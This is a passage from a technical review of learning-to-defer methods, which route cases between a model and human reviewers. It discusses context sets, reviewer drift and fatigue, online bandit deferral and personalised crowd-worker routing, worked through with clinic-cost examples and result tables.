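Fine-tuning is the simpler alternative. It starts from the shared policy and makes one to 20 small adjustments to its final layers, using the context set as training data. It needs no extra network or special training, but it improved accuracy less than the context-set network did. It also does much of its computing when the reviewer changes. In the CIFAR-100 test, a pass over 5,000 images took 10 seconds with the shared policy, 15 with either version of the context-set network and 248 with fine-tuning. The test drew a new reviewer for every small batch of images, so a clinic that changes reviewers once a shift would barely notice the difference.

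### What happens without a context set

Some reviewers will start work before anyone has collected a context set from them. Tailor and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by replacing the context set with zeros. The system then almost stopped deferring, and coverage, the fraction of cases the model decides itself, reached nearly 99%. They consider this safe because the system should not rely on a reviewer when it has no information about them.

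A context-set policy can safely stop deferring only if the model is accurate enough to work alone. At the two-reviewer site, a model that is 80% accurate makes 80 errors a month alone and 70 under the shared policy, so stopping deferral would add 10 errors a month. If the model were only 60% accurate, stopping would add 90.

Even there, it is hard to say whether not deferring was right, because the description of the experiment is inconsistent. The researchers call the test their most diverse setting but give its overlap as 0.95, the least diverse setting in their main experiment. If 0.95 is correct, the average reviewer was right on 96% of images, so the model would improve accuracy by deciding almost every case itself only if it did better than that. If they meant 0.1, the average reviewer was right on 27%, and it was sensible for the model to decide the cases itself.

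The method doesn't guarantee this caution either. The network never received an empty context set in training, and Tailor and colleagues note that its response to one could be unpredictable. They suggest training a separate shared policy as a fallback, which seems the better choice wherever the average reviewer outperforms the model. Fine-tuning already has this fallback, because without a context set it leaves the shared policy unchanged.

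### Describing a reviewer by statistics

A network that reads class labels can learn rules that hold only for the reviewers it trained with. For example, if every training reviewer who is good at melanoma is also good at the other cancers, the network may treat skill at melanoma as a sign of skill at all of them, even though the next reviewer may not fit that pattern. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (Strong, Saha and colleagues, 2025) aims to avoid this by basing deferral on explicit statistics about each reviewer, without using the identity of the class or reviewer that each statistic describes.

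For each class $k$, their method keeps a probability distribution over the reviewer's unknown accuracy $\theta_k$. It uses the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and is easy to update. If all accuracies are equally plausible at the start, and the reviewer then gets $t_k$ of $n_k$ cases right, the updated distribution is

$$\theta_k\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+t_k,\;1+n_k-t_k),\qquad \text{with mean } \frac{1+t_k}{2+n_k}.$$

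Suppose a new radiologist gets 9 of 10 nodule scans right. The distribution for her accuracy is then Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If she gets 45 of 50 right, it is Beta(46, 6), with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.04. She scores 90% in both cases, but if the clinic's model is 85% accurate, a rule based on the mean would leave nodule scans to the model after the first 10 and defer them to her after 50. The probability that she is more accurate than the model rises from 51% to 80%.

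These counts are for one kind of case, so collecting fifty answers for each of seven kinds of skin lesion would take 350 answers, nearly as many as the 400 that the two-reviewer site collected to tailor a policy. A context set of 50 traffic signs has about one image for each of the 43 classes, so the system has to infer most of a new reviewer's profile from data on earlier reviewers.

In 2026 the same researchers published a revised version of the method, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, whose deferral network receives no class names. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, the network's input for each case is six numbers. Two are the model's confidence in its own top answer and in the class the reviewer is best at. The other four are the mean and variance of the reviewer's estimated accuracy on each of those two classes. Renaming all the classes consistently would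 not change these numbers, so the network cannot learn a rule about a particular class. However, the input describes the reviewer only by accuracy per class, so it leaves out the finer strengths that attention can detect.

The 2025 paper tested its method on four medical image datasets. Its best-known result, a relative gain of up to 28%, comes from Blood Cells, a set of microscope images, with unfamiliar reviewers and an overlap of 0.2. Strong and colleagues report a score of 0.83 for their method and 0.65 for the comparison method, a difference of 18 percentage points. The score averages system accuracy over every possible deferral rate, and the system could choose among several reviewers for each image. A clinic with one deferral rate and one radiologist on duty could see a much smaller or larger gain. As in the earlier experiments, the lead over a shared policy shrank as the overlap rose.

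The gains in the revised paper are smaller. The summary gives these scores for reviewers with very uneven skills, alongside those of the method from Tailor and colleagues:

| Dataset and reviewers | Identity-free policy | Context-set network |
|---|---|---|
| Blood Cells, familiar | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Blood Cells, unfamiliar | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Skin lesions, unfamiliar | 0.77 | 0.73 |

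On Blood Cells, moving from familiar to unfamiliar reviewers lowered the identity-free policy's score by 1 point and the older context-set network's by 4, as one would expect if the older network had learned rules specific to its training reviewers. With simulated reviewers whose skills were steadier across classes, all the methods performed about equally well. The revised paper also includes a test with real people, who had labelled noisy photographs in the ImageNet-16H dataset. The lead with unfamiliar reviewers in that test was 3 points, 0.66 against 0.63.

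### Training with a few dozen answers per reviewer

A short context set makes it easy to add a reviewer, but someone still has to collect the answers that train the policy. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce that work for a policy tailored to one reviewer. Bary and colleagues describe the method as a three-stage process that approximates the reviewer's decisions. It estimates how the reviewer would have answered cases they never saw, then trains the deferral policy on these estimates as if they were real answers. The method makes it easier to replace a reviewer, but the policy can't adapt to the new one without a new estimator.

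Ramgolam and colleagues extended the idea to a whole population with a single model. They first trained an image network on the true answers. A second network then learned, from each reviewer's context set, to predict whether that reviewer would be right on a given image. They also trained this network on images the reviewer had not judged. Whenever it was at least 95% confident about a lightly altered copy of an image, it was trained to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. The researchers then filled in the reviewer's missing answers, using the true answer where the network predicted the reviewer would be right and a random wrong answer elsewhere. Finally, they trained an adaptive policy on the completed records.

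The experiments used CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The ten simulated reviewers each knew roughly 80% of the classes, and the test again mixed five familiar reviewers with five new ones.

| Dataset | Answers per reviewer | Model alone | Shared policy | Fine-tuned policy | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 90.4% | 91.8% | 92.5% | 93.2% |
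| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.3% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Traffic signs | 86 | 74.8% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 92.9% |

These results were close to those of the same policies trained on complete records. For CIFAR-10, about 1,000 answers from ten reviewers did nearly as well as the 450,000 that full training would use. Most of the improvement on two of the datasets came from deferring at all rather than from adapting to the reviewer. On the traffic signs, the shared policy gained 15.4 points over the model, and adapting to the reviewer added 2.7. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 9.5 and 3.3. Adaptation accounted for half the gain only on the clothing pictures, where the whole gain was 2.8 points.

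Another major reason the method needs so few answers is that each of the researchers' constructed reviewers is always right on the classes they know and always wrong on the others. One answer per class therefore reveals the whole profile, and even the smallest training sets had two. A real radiologist who reads fractures with 70% accuracy will get two in a row right about half the time, and the method could not then distinguish her from an expert. Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a starting set in which a reviewer is consistently right or consistently wrong on each type of input, and that noise in those first answers can do disproportionate damage.

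### Whether adaptive policies remove the trade-off

An adaptive policy adjusts to whoever is on duty, which removes the worst case of mismatch, where a policy keeps relying on the strengths of a reviewer who has left. But it has drawbacks of its own, and it offers the benefits of tailoring only under certain conditions.

Every context set requires cases with known answers and a reviewer with time to judge them. At $5 an answer, the 140-case set for skin lesions costs $700. The two-reviewer site avoids 20 errors a month when its policy matches the reviewer, or about one error per working day, which saves $50. A context set of that size for a stand-in would take 14 working days to pay for itself, and a 50-case set would take five. For a doctor who covers a single shift, the shared policy is cheaper. Tailoring makes more sense for a stand-in who returns every month, because the site can reuse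 the answers for as long as that person's accuracy stays about the same.

A system can also learn about reviewers from their ordinary work. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues developed an algorithm that updates its policy after each case, even as reviewers come and go, and needs to see only the result of the option it chose. They proved upper limits on its regret, the total extra loss compared with the best policy in hindsight. In general, the limit grows with the number of cases $T$ as $T^{2/3}$, so the limit on average regret per case falls as $T^{-1/3}$, and halving it takes eight times as many cases. The limit also rises with the number of reviewers. This approach needs no context set, but the system makes errors on live cases while it learns, which may be acceptable for sorting photographs but less so for reading scans.

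Tailor and colleagues also assume that future reviewers come from the same population as the training reviewers. They argue that radiologists at one hospital will have had similar training and certification. That is plausible for a new member of staff, but less so for a doctor brought in from elsewhere during a shortage, which is one of the situations the method is meant for. The identity-free approach loosens this assumption, since a reviewer may be strong on classes that no training reviewer knew well, but it still has to estimate each reviewer's accuracy from the context set.

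How hard that is depends on how distinct the reviewers are. On CIFAR-10, a context set of 50 images contains about five per class. At an overlap of 0.1, a reviewer who is not a specialist in a class gets all five right about once in 4,000 times, so the specialists stand out at once. At an overlap of 0.8 it happens 37% of the time. The summary of *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* includes a formula for the number of cases per class that is enough to identify a reviewer's best class. For $K$ classes, a gap $\Delta$ between the reviewer's best and second-best accuracy, and a permitted failure rate $\delta$, the number is

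$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{2}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

With seven classes and a 5% failure rate, a gap of 80 points requires 18 cases per class, while a gap of 10 points requires about 1,130. The formula often overestimates the number needed, but halving the gap still quadruples that number. The simulated specialists have gaps near the large end of this range, so they require relatively few cases.

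Real reviewers may be very different from simulated ones. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) criticises the usual simulations as simplistic because they make a reviewer's skill depend on a single feature of the case, such as its class, or on no feature at all. Human errors probably depend on how difficult a case is. If the same blurred scan is hard for every radiologist, they will tend to make errors on the same cases, and there will be less to gain from tailoring deferral to one of them.

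CIFAR-10 allows a direct check, because 2,571 crowd workers have labelled its test images. Mou and colleagues report that these workers were right 94.9% of the time on average. In the simulation by Tailor and colleagues, reviewers reach that average at an overlap of about 0.94, at the end of the range where the adaptive policy's lead had almost disappeared. Some workers did much worse than others. But among those whose accuracy fell sharply during a session, the workers who did very badly on attention checks were close to chance for most of it, which Mou and colleagues interpret as a sign of disengaged or random answering. A site could identify such people with a few test questions and stop sending them cases, without an adaptive policy.

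## Reviewers whose accuracy changes during use

A tailored policy can go out of date even when the reviewer stays the same, because that person's accuracy may change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study in which 197 radiologists read test cases at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly read as normal, was 82.74% between 8 and 10 in the morning and 71.70% between 10 and noon, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 per 100 healthy cases.

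That is a large change, but it doesn't look like steadily growing fatigue, because specificity was back at 81.39% in mid-afternoon before falling to 73.95% late in the afternoon. The study found that the hour had no clear effect on how well radiologists detected lesions. It also adjusted for the radiologists' experience, which suggests that it compared different people reading at different times instead of following each person through a day. It is therefore better evidence that timing matters on average than that any one radiologist's specificity changes by 11 points.

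### Drift in routine work

Studies of routine readings find smaller changes, and not always in the same direction. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women. Their cancer detection rate did not measurably change as they read 200 women's scans without a break of 20 minutes or more. The odds ratio for detection was 0.998 for every five additional women, with a 95% interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. At the lower end of that interval, the odds of detection would fall by about a fifth over 200 women, so a steep decline is unlikely, but the study does not rule out a modest one.

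*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examined 2.9 million readings in Norway and found that true positives and false positives both became less common further into a batch. *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, describes a US study in which the odds of calling women back instead rose with every hour of the day. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) also found more suspicious readings later in the day, but the average score rose by only 0.005 per hour on a five-point scale.

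Reviewers also differ in whether their accuracy falls at night. According to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, 32 radiology fellows made errors that affected care on 2% of CT scans by day and 3% by night. Only 69% of the fellows did worse at night, so a policy that assumed they all did would have been wrong about nearly a third of them.

CIFAR-10H is a rare record of individuals answering one case after another. It contains the answers, in order, of 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 images in a single session. Mou and colleagues found only 18 workers (0.7%) whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first 100 images to the second, and nine of them had passed the attention checks. If every worker had a steady accuracy of 95%, chance would produce one or two such declines, so most of these declines are probably real.

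### When tracking drift can pay

In the gain formula, a reviewer whose accuracy changes during the day counts as several reviewers, one for each period. Each $a_i$ is the reviewer's accuracy in one period, and $w_i$ is the share of cases that arrive in that period. If a reviewer is right on 90% of one kind of case in the morning and 70% in the afternoon, and the model is right on 80%, a policy that changes at midday gains 5 points over one that doesn't. At the two-reviewer site, which has 200 such cases a month, that means 10 fewer errors a month. If the reviewer's accuracy instead falls from 95% to 85%, the gain is zero, because the policy should defer to them all day.

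Mou and colleagues make the same point in their theory. The event that matters is what they call a temporal crossing, when the reviewer goes from more accurate than the model to less accurate, or back. Even the 11-point fall in the mammography study would change who should decide only if the model's performance lay between the higher and lower figures.

Tracking drift also takes more data. The two-reviewer site bought 400 answers to estimate one reviewer's accuracy on two groups of cases. Splitting those answers across four periods of the day would leave 50 for each combination of group and period, and an estimate of 80% from 50 answers has a standard error of almost 6 points.

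### A deferral policy that depends on time

Mou and colleagues built two versions of such a policy. Both keep the classifier fixed, since an image's correct label does not change over time, and vary only the deferral score.

The per-step version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a session, so a 50-case session has 50 deferral scores. When the seventh case arrives, the system compares the seventh deferral score with the model's scores. The deferral scores don't depend on how the reviewer has been doing that day.

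The recurrent version uses a network with a memory that it updates after each case. Its inputs are the new case and whether the reviewer was right the last time this was recorded. During training, the researchers give the network this result for every case. In use, it receives a new result only when it defers a case, and between deferrals it keeps using the last one.

The comparison method is an ordinary tailored policy fitted to all of the same reviewer's answers, ignoring when each was given. The difference between it and the other two therefore measures how much a tailored policy loses by assuming that a reviewer's accuracy is constant when it drifts.

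For the main test, the researchers chose three CIFAR-10H workers with distinct patterns of drift and smoothed each worker's record into a curve of accuracy over 50 steps. Simulated reviewers then followed these curves. At a given step, a reviewer was equally likely to be right on every image.

| Worker | Pattern of accuracy | Fixed policy | Per-step | Recurrent | Recurrent, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
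| 454 | Nearly perfect, then a sharp fall | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 | Brief collapse to about 15%, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 | Improves, later declines and partly recovers | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Both versions gained 0.9 to 3.5 points. They deferred more while the worker was accurate and kept more images when accuracy fell, whereas the fixed policy used one rule throughout. Gains of this size would prevent 4 to 14 errors a month at a site with 400 monthly cases.

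These figures come from workers whom the researchers picked for their drifting accuracy, and from training data that no site could collect. The simulation drew new answers each time the network trained on a sequence, about nine million per reviewer in total.

Mou and colleagues also replayed the 200 answers that each worker actually gave. The recurrent version beat the fixed policy by 3.8 points for worker 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0) and 1.8 points for worker 1004 (0.5 to 3.3). For worker 54 the gain was 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9), so it may be zero. The replay addresses one weakness of the simulation by reflecting that real workers find some images harder than others. But the accuracy curves used in training came from these same 200 answers, so the policy for worker 454 had in effect already learned when that worker would stop paying attention. The test can't show whether the worker would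 do so at the same point in another session.

### Simulated radiologists and moderators

The chest X-ray experiment used the CheXpert dataset, which has 224,316 images and labels for 14 findings such as fractures. No record of individual radiologists' accuracy over time exists for these images, so the researchers constructed one. They took the shape of the drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. In that study, agreement between the preliminary and final reports fell as the day went on and partly recovered after lunch.

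Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that the system scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With a separate model for each weekday, the average over the 14 findings rose from 0.792 under the fixed policy to 0.837 with the per-step version and 0.836 with the recurrent one. With a drift pattern from emergency-department reports, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively. Most of the benefit came from findings on which the classifier was weak. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest, the per-step version raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.767.

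These gains depend on greatly exaggerated drift. The researchers first stretched the weekly pattern to run from 69.5% to 88.5%, the range they found in published results for three radiologists. That range reflects differences between findings and between people, not changes in one person over time. Even then, they judged the drift too small to change any deferral decisions over the week, so they doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the changes within each day by six, or by three for the emergency department. The resulting radiologist's accuracy varies between chance and perfect. Mou and colleagues call this a stress test and say that it does not estimate real performance. For a site, the more useful result may be that a 19-point swing over a week was not enough to make tracking worthwhile with this model.

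The hate-speech experiment also used invented accuracy curves, over sequences of ten tweets. The classifier alone was right about 88% of the time. The recurrent version gained 1.35 points over the fixed policy with a reviewer whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, 1.33 with one who warmed up and then tired, and 0.88 with one who improved with practice from 65% to about 94%. A real moderator is unlikely to decline that much in ten tweets, so the experiment tests the mechanism without showing how large the benefit is likely to be.

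### When the reviewer departs from the pattern

Without any feedback, the recurrent version did 0.36 points worse for worker 454 and less than 0.05 points worse for the other two. The 0.36 figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.21. Feedback added so little because the simulated reviewer's accuracy followed the same curve in training and testing. If a worker's accuracy always drops sharply after the thirtieth image, knowing that the current image is the thirty-fifth is almost as useful as seeing the worker's errors.

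The researchers tested what happens when the pattern breaks by lowering the reviewer's accuracy for five steps at various points in the session, without retraining. The table shows the recurrent version's lead over the fixed policy during the drop, and how much of that lead came from feedback.

| Worker | Lead, no drop | Lead, 15-point drop | Feedback's share, no drop | Feedback's share, 15-point drop |
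|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.33 points | 2.43 points | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 1004 | 2.15 points | 0.74 points | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| 54 | 0.90 points | 0.15 points | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Feedback helped more as the drop in accuracy deepened, but it recovered only part of the loss. For worker 54, the tailored policy had a small lead over the fixed policy with feedback and did slightly worse without it. The lead returned to its usual level once the drop ended.

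Late feedback did more harm than inaccurate feedback. For worker 454, delivering results only every ten steps cut their contribution from 0.36 to 0.15 points, while reversing 30% of the results at random cut it to 0.27. The delay could be much longer in a clinic, where a biopsy result may take days and a missed cancer may not be found for years. A policy that relies on a reviewer's recent errors suits work where someone can check answers within minutes.

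Sessions can also run longer than expected. In another test, the researchers extended sessions from 50 steps to 60 and changed the reviewer's accuracy in the last ten. The recurrent version continued as before, while the per-step version reused its last deferral score. The table shows each version's lead over the fixed policy in those ten steps.

| Worker and version | Reviewer 10 points worse | Reviewer unchanged | Reviewer 10 points better |
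|---|---|---|---|
| 454, per-step | +9.4 | +7.8 | +6.5 |
| 454, recurrent | +8.2 | +6.9 | +5.7 |
| 1004, per-step | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| 1004, recurrent | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 54, per-step | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 54, recurrent | −1.6 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

The simpler, per-step version never performed worse than the fixed policy, but the recurrent network sometimes did. The results suggest that the recurrent network kept deferring too often to worker 54 after that worker got worse, and too rarely to worker 1004 after that worker improved. A site whose shifts often run past the planned hours would have reason to prefer the per-step version, or to return to a shared policy once those hours are over.

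### A recovery that the system cannot see

A system that learns from deferred cases can detect a decline in the reviewer's accuracy more easily than a recovery. While it is deferring, a run of errors shows that the reviewer has become less accurate. If the system then decides the cases itself, it gets no new results from the reviewer, so its record ends with an error even if the reviewer has since improved. Mou and colleagues suggest that the system occasionally defer a case to check whether the reviewer has recovered.

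Suppose the day radiologist at the clinic with the 85% accurate model falls ill and her accuracy on nodule scans drops from 95% to 70%, so the system stops deferring to her. If she recovers but the system still doesn't defer to her, the clinic makes 10 avoidable errors per 100 nodule scans. If the system sends her 20 scans as a test and resumes deferring when she gets at least 17 right, it will resume 98% of the time if she has fully recovered and 11% of the time if she is still at 70%. In the second case, the test scans add three errors on average.

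Three errors matter little in fraud review or photo labelling, but the clinic would knowingly give some patients a worse reading. It could instead let the model's answer stand while she reads the same scans for comparison, or give her 20 old scans with known answers. At $5 an answer, either option costs $100 and puts no patient at additional risk, but the first works only once the clinic has established the true diagnoses.

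### Learning while reviewers come and go

Dang and colleagues' method builds this kind of testing into every decision. For each case, the system scores every possible answer and every available reviewer. It usually takes the highest-scoring option, but with a certain probability it picks one at random. It then learns only how the chosen option did. If it answered the case itself, it learns whether it was right, but not what the right answer was. If it deferred, it learns whether that reviewer was right and what the consultation cost. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees the payout only of the slot machine they played.

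The regret guarantee says that the system's average loss per case approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. It holds even if cases arrive in any order and reviewers join, leave or change. But the proof assumes that scores are linear and that one fixed linear policy could do essentially as well as choosing the best linear policy separately for each case. The proof handles drift by treating time, or any other known state of the system, as an input. If a reviewer drifts for reasons that the inputs don't capture, even the best fixed policy will perform poorly, so matching it is of little use. A stronger guarantee requires one option to be almost certainly the best on every case. Dang and colleagues do not claim that their experiments meet this condition.

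Exploration causes many errors at the start. In the version with the general guarantee, the system chooses at random at case $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half, which means about 79 random choices in the first 400 cases. These include random answers as well as random deferrals, so on a yes-or-no question with one reviewer available, the system would answer "yes" in a third of them and "no" in another third, regardless of the scan. At the two-reviewer site, this would cause about 17 more errors in the first month than the shared policy would make on the same cases, nearly cancelling out the 20 errors that a matched tailored policy avoids. A site could limit the extra errors by randomising only between the model's best answer and the reviewer, but the published guarantee would not automatically apply.

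In the experiments, the system explored even more, choosing at random half the time for the first 400 cases and 10% of the time by the ten-thousandth. The main test used 100,000 news stories in four categories and three simulated reviewers, each perfect on two categories and guessing on the others. Their availability and areas of expertise changed during the run. Overall accuracy rose as the system learned, and it mostly chose reviewers who classified their stories correctly. The two-reviewer site would take more than 20 years to receive 100,000 cases.

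A smaller test used three artificial reviewers built from the same CIFAR-10H workers' labels. The researchers added errors outside each reviewer's area of expertise, which lowered the reviewers' average accuracy to about 44%, and added noise to the images. The learned policy was right on 65.2% of images, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that deferred to a random reviewer whenever the model's confidence was below one half. But the policy deferred 95% of the images, compared with 55% for the baseline, and it sent the most images to the reviewer who was least accurate on the images they received. Neither availability nor expertise changed during the test, so there is still no evidence that the method can adapt when real people's availability or expertise changes.

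Choosing reviewers uniformly at random is a crude way to explore. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that favours reviewers whose value is still uncertain. The system also learns to correct a reviewer's predictable errors, as one might subtract two degrees from a forecast that always runs warm. Its early corrections are poor, so a useful reviewer can seem not worth asking. If the system then stops asking that reviewer, it loses the data it needs to improve the corrections. The method therefore allows for error in the corrections when it decides whom to ask. On four test streams, it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the reviewers' answers unchanged. It requires the true outcome of every case, so it suits forecasting better than diagnosis.

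### When deferral itself causes the fatigue

In the experiments of Mou and colleagues, the reviewer's accuracy depends on the position in the session and not on how much work the system has sent. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* ties it to workload instead. If $z$ is the number of cases deferred to the reviewer so far, accuracy follows a curve in two parts:

$$a(z)=\begin{cases}a_0+(a_{\text{peak}}-a_0)\,(z/z_1)^2 & \text{if } z\le z_1,\\[4pt] a_{\text{low}}+\dfrac{a_{\text{peak}}-a_{\text{low}}}{1+e^{\kappa(z-z_2)}} & \text{if } z>z_1.\end{cases}$$

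The reviewer's accuracy rises from $a_0$ to a peak after $z_1$ cases, then declines towards $a_{\text{low}}$, falling fastest around case $z_2$. The constant $\kappa$ sets how abrupt the decline is.

Each deferral now affects the reviewer's accuracy on later cases, so comparing the reviewer with the model one case at a time is no longer optimal. If a radiologist reads well for about 40 cases, the system should send her the day's 40 hardest scans rather than the first 40 to arrive. The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every correct decision and a growing penalty when the share of deferred cases fell outside a set range. They varied the fatigue curve at random during training, so the policy needs a count of the cases the reviewer has handled but not a fatigue curve fitted to that reviewer.

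The table gives results on CIFAR-100 under fatigue patterns that the policy had no special training for. Each score is accuracy averaged over all coverage levels.

| Simulated reviewer | Workload-based policy | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Tires gradually | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Falls from over 90% to under 50% within 80 steps | 71.7% | 67.5% |

The lead was more than 4 points with each of the two reviewers who tired and about 2.4 points with the one whose accuracy stayed above 80%. With that reviewer, sharing the work with the model was no better than leaving it all to one of them. On three other datasets, with a mixture of fatigue patterns, the lead was between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

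Real reviewers may not follow such curves. The policy again did best in a test based on the pattern in an older mammography study, where radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. But the reviewer in the test was still simulated, and the study of more than a million women found no such fall over 200 readings. A workload-based policy could withhold cases from screening experts who are still reading well. The model also treats every case as equally tiring and includes no recovery until the next session, although the trainee radiologists' reports improved after lunch.

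### The cost to the people being tracked

Policies that follow a reviewer's recent accuracy require a running record of that person's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and say that organisations should use them only for deferral decisions. They also want reviewers to be able to override the system, because it takes over more cases when it estimates that a reviewer is less reliable, which reduces human oversight if the model is the one in error.

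The experiments give some idea of how much accuracy a site would lose by protecting workers. The recurrent policy without feedback, which keeps no live record of errors, lost at most 0.36 points when the reviewer followed the expected pattern. Training it still requires a history of that person's accuracy over a session, which is itself sensitive. The workload-based policy needs only a count of cases, which most employers already have. A site could start with one of these policies and add live tracking only if it finds that its reviewers often depart from their usual pattern.

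The records would also be a poor basis for judging staff. They contain only the cases that the system deferred, and it selects those cases differently for each person. A radiologist who receives the scans that are hardest for the model may have a higher error rate than a less skilled colleague who receives easier ones.

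## Case routing fitted to individual crowd workers

Several crowd workers have often labelled the same items, so researchers can test routing policies using each worker's real answers. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) used such records in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* to compare a policy that distinguishes between workers with one that treats them as interchangeable.

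### Five workers labelling biomedical text

Five crowd workers had all labelled the same passages from biomedical journals, judging whether each contained scientific content or something else, such as an acknowledgement of funding. A correct label earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the researchers subtracted a penalty for each human answer, right or wrong. They trained on 70% of the passages and tested on the rest, using five random splits. Each increase of 0.05 in the penalty lowered the workers' total reward by 15, which implies that the test set had about 300 passages.

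Their method learns from records of past decisions, which show how the chosen action turned out but not how the alternatives would have. A company that offered a customer one price doesn't know what another price would have earned. To correct for this, the method gives more weight to records of actions that people chose less often in similar cases. If people chose an action a quarter of the time, each record of it counts four times when the system estimates how well a model that always chose that action would do.

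Write $d(x)$ for the probability of deferring case $x$, $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the probability that the model chooses action $a$, and $\hat\pi_0(a\mid x)$ for the estimated probability that the people in the records chose it. With reward $r_i$ on case $i$ and cost $C$ per human answer, training maximises

$$\sum_i\left[d(x_i)\,(r_i-C)+\big(1-d(x_i)\big)\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i\right].$$

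The first term is the reward from the human's decision, and the second estimates the reward the model's decision would have received. Training adjusts the model and the deferral policy together. In the personalised version, $d$ becomes a set of probabilities, one for the model and one for each worker. All five workers are available for every passage, so this policy chooses whether to ask a person and which person to ask. In a clinic with one radiologist on duty, it could choose only whether to ask.

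The table shows the total reward on the test set.

| Cost per human answer | Random worker | Model alone | Pooled routing | Personalised routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 | 270.4 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 | 257.3 |
| 0.1 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 | 245.2 |
| 0.3 | 160.3 | 231.2 | 230.3 | 229.8 |
| 0.5 | 100.3 | 231.2 | 231.2 | 230.3 |

When human answers were free, pooled routing did exactly as well as a random worker, and personalised routing got 20 more passages right than either. Its lead shrank to 5.5 passages when each answer cost 0.1 and disappeared at 0.3, where human answers cost too much to be worth requesting.

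Training the model and the policy together also mattered. When the researchers trained the model first and the policy second, pooled routing with free human answers scored only 231.5. This was almost the same as the model alone, although a random worker would have done better.

The same five workers supplied the answers for training and testing, and all were available throughout. The experiment therefore measured the gain from personalised routing, but not how well that routing holds up when workers leave or are unavailable.

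### Matching strengths or excluding a weak worker

The five workers were right on 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64% of the passages. The personalised policy used all of them except Worker 5. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy can identify someone who underperforms everyone else. But a supervisor who knew only the five accuracy rates could also have decided to exclude Worker 5.

A policy that chooses among workers can gain in two ways: by favouring people who are better overall, and by matching people to the cases they are best at. If $a_i(x)$ is worker $i$'s accuracy on cases like $x$ and there are $n$ workers, the most it can gain over picking a worker at random is

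$$\underbrace{\max_i\mathbb{E}[a_i(x)]-\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}[a_i(x)]}_{\text{using the best worker}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i a_i(x)\big]-\max_i\mathbb{E}[a_i(x)]}_{\text{matching workers to cases}}.$$

The first part needs one number per worker. The second needs a profile of each worker's strengths, which takes far more data to estimate.

For the five workers, the first part is 93% minus the average of 83.6%, or 9.4 percentage points. On 300 passages that is about 28 more correct answers, which is more than the total gain of 20 from personalised routing. The next table compares personalised routing with two rules that ignore the passage's content, when human answers are free.

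| Rule | Correct answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Pick any worker at random | about 250 |
| Drop Worker 5 and pick from the other four at random | about 265 |
| Personalised routing | 270 |
| Always ask Worker 2 | about 279 |

Dropping Worker 5 gives three-quarters of the gain. Always asking Worker 2 beats personalised routing and would still do so at costs of 0.05 and 0.1, with rewards of about 264 and 249. These estimates are rough because the published accuracies cover all the passages, including the training ones, and a site would have to identify the best worker from limited data. A small mistake would hardly matter, though, because a site that chose Worker 4 would still get about 270 right.

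The policy may still have matched some passages to suitable workers and lost the benefit elsewhere through estimation errors. To find out, researchers would need to compare personalised routing with the best single worker, but the human baseline here was a worker picked at random.

The researchers' simulations support the same conclusion, since the gains were largest when the only thing to learn was who was better overall. In one version, three artificial workers were right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time on every kind of case, and personalisation raised the total reward by 4.2% on a set of images and 9.3% on a set of texts. In the other, each worker was a separate model trained on a different sample of the data, so their errors varied from case to case. Personalisation then added only 0.5% and 0.9%, both within the margin of error.

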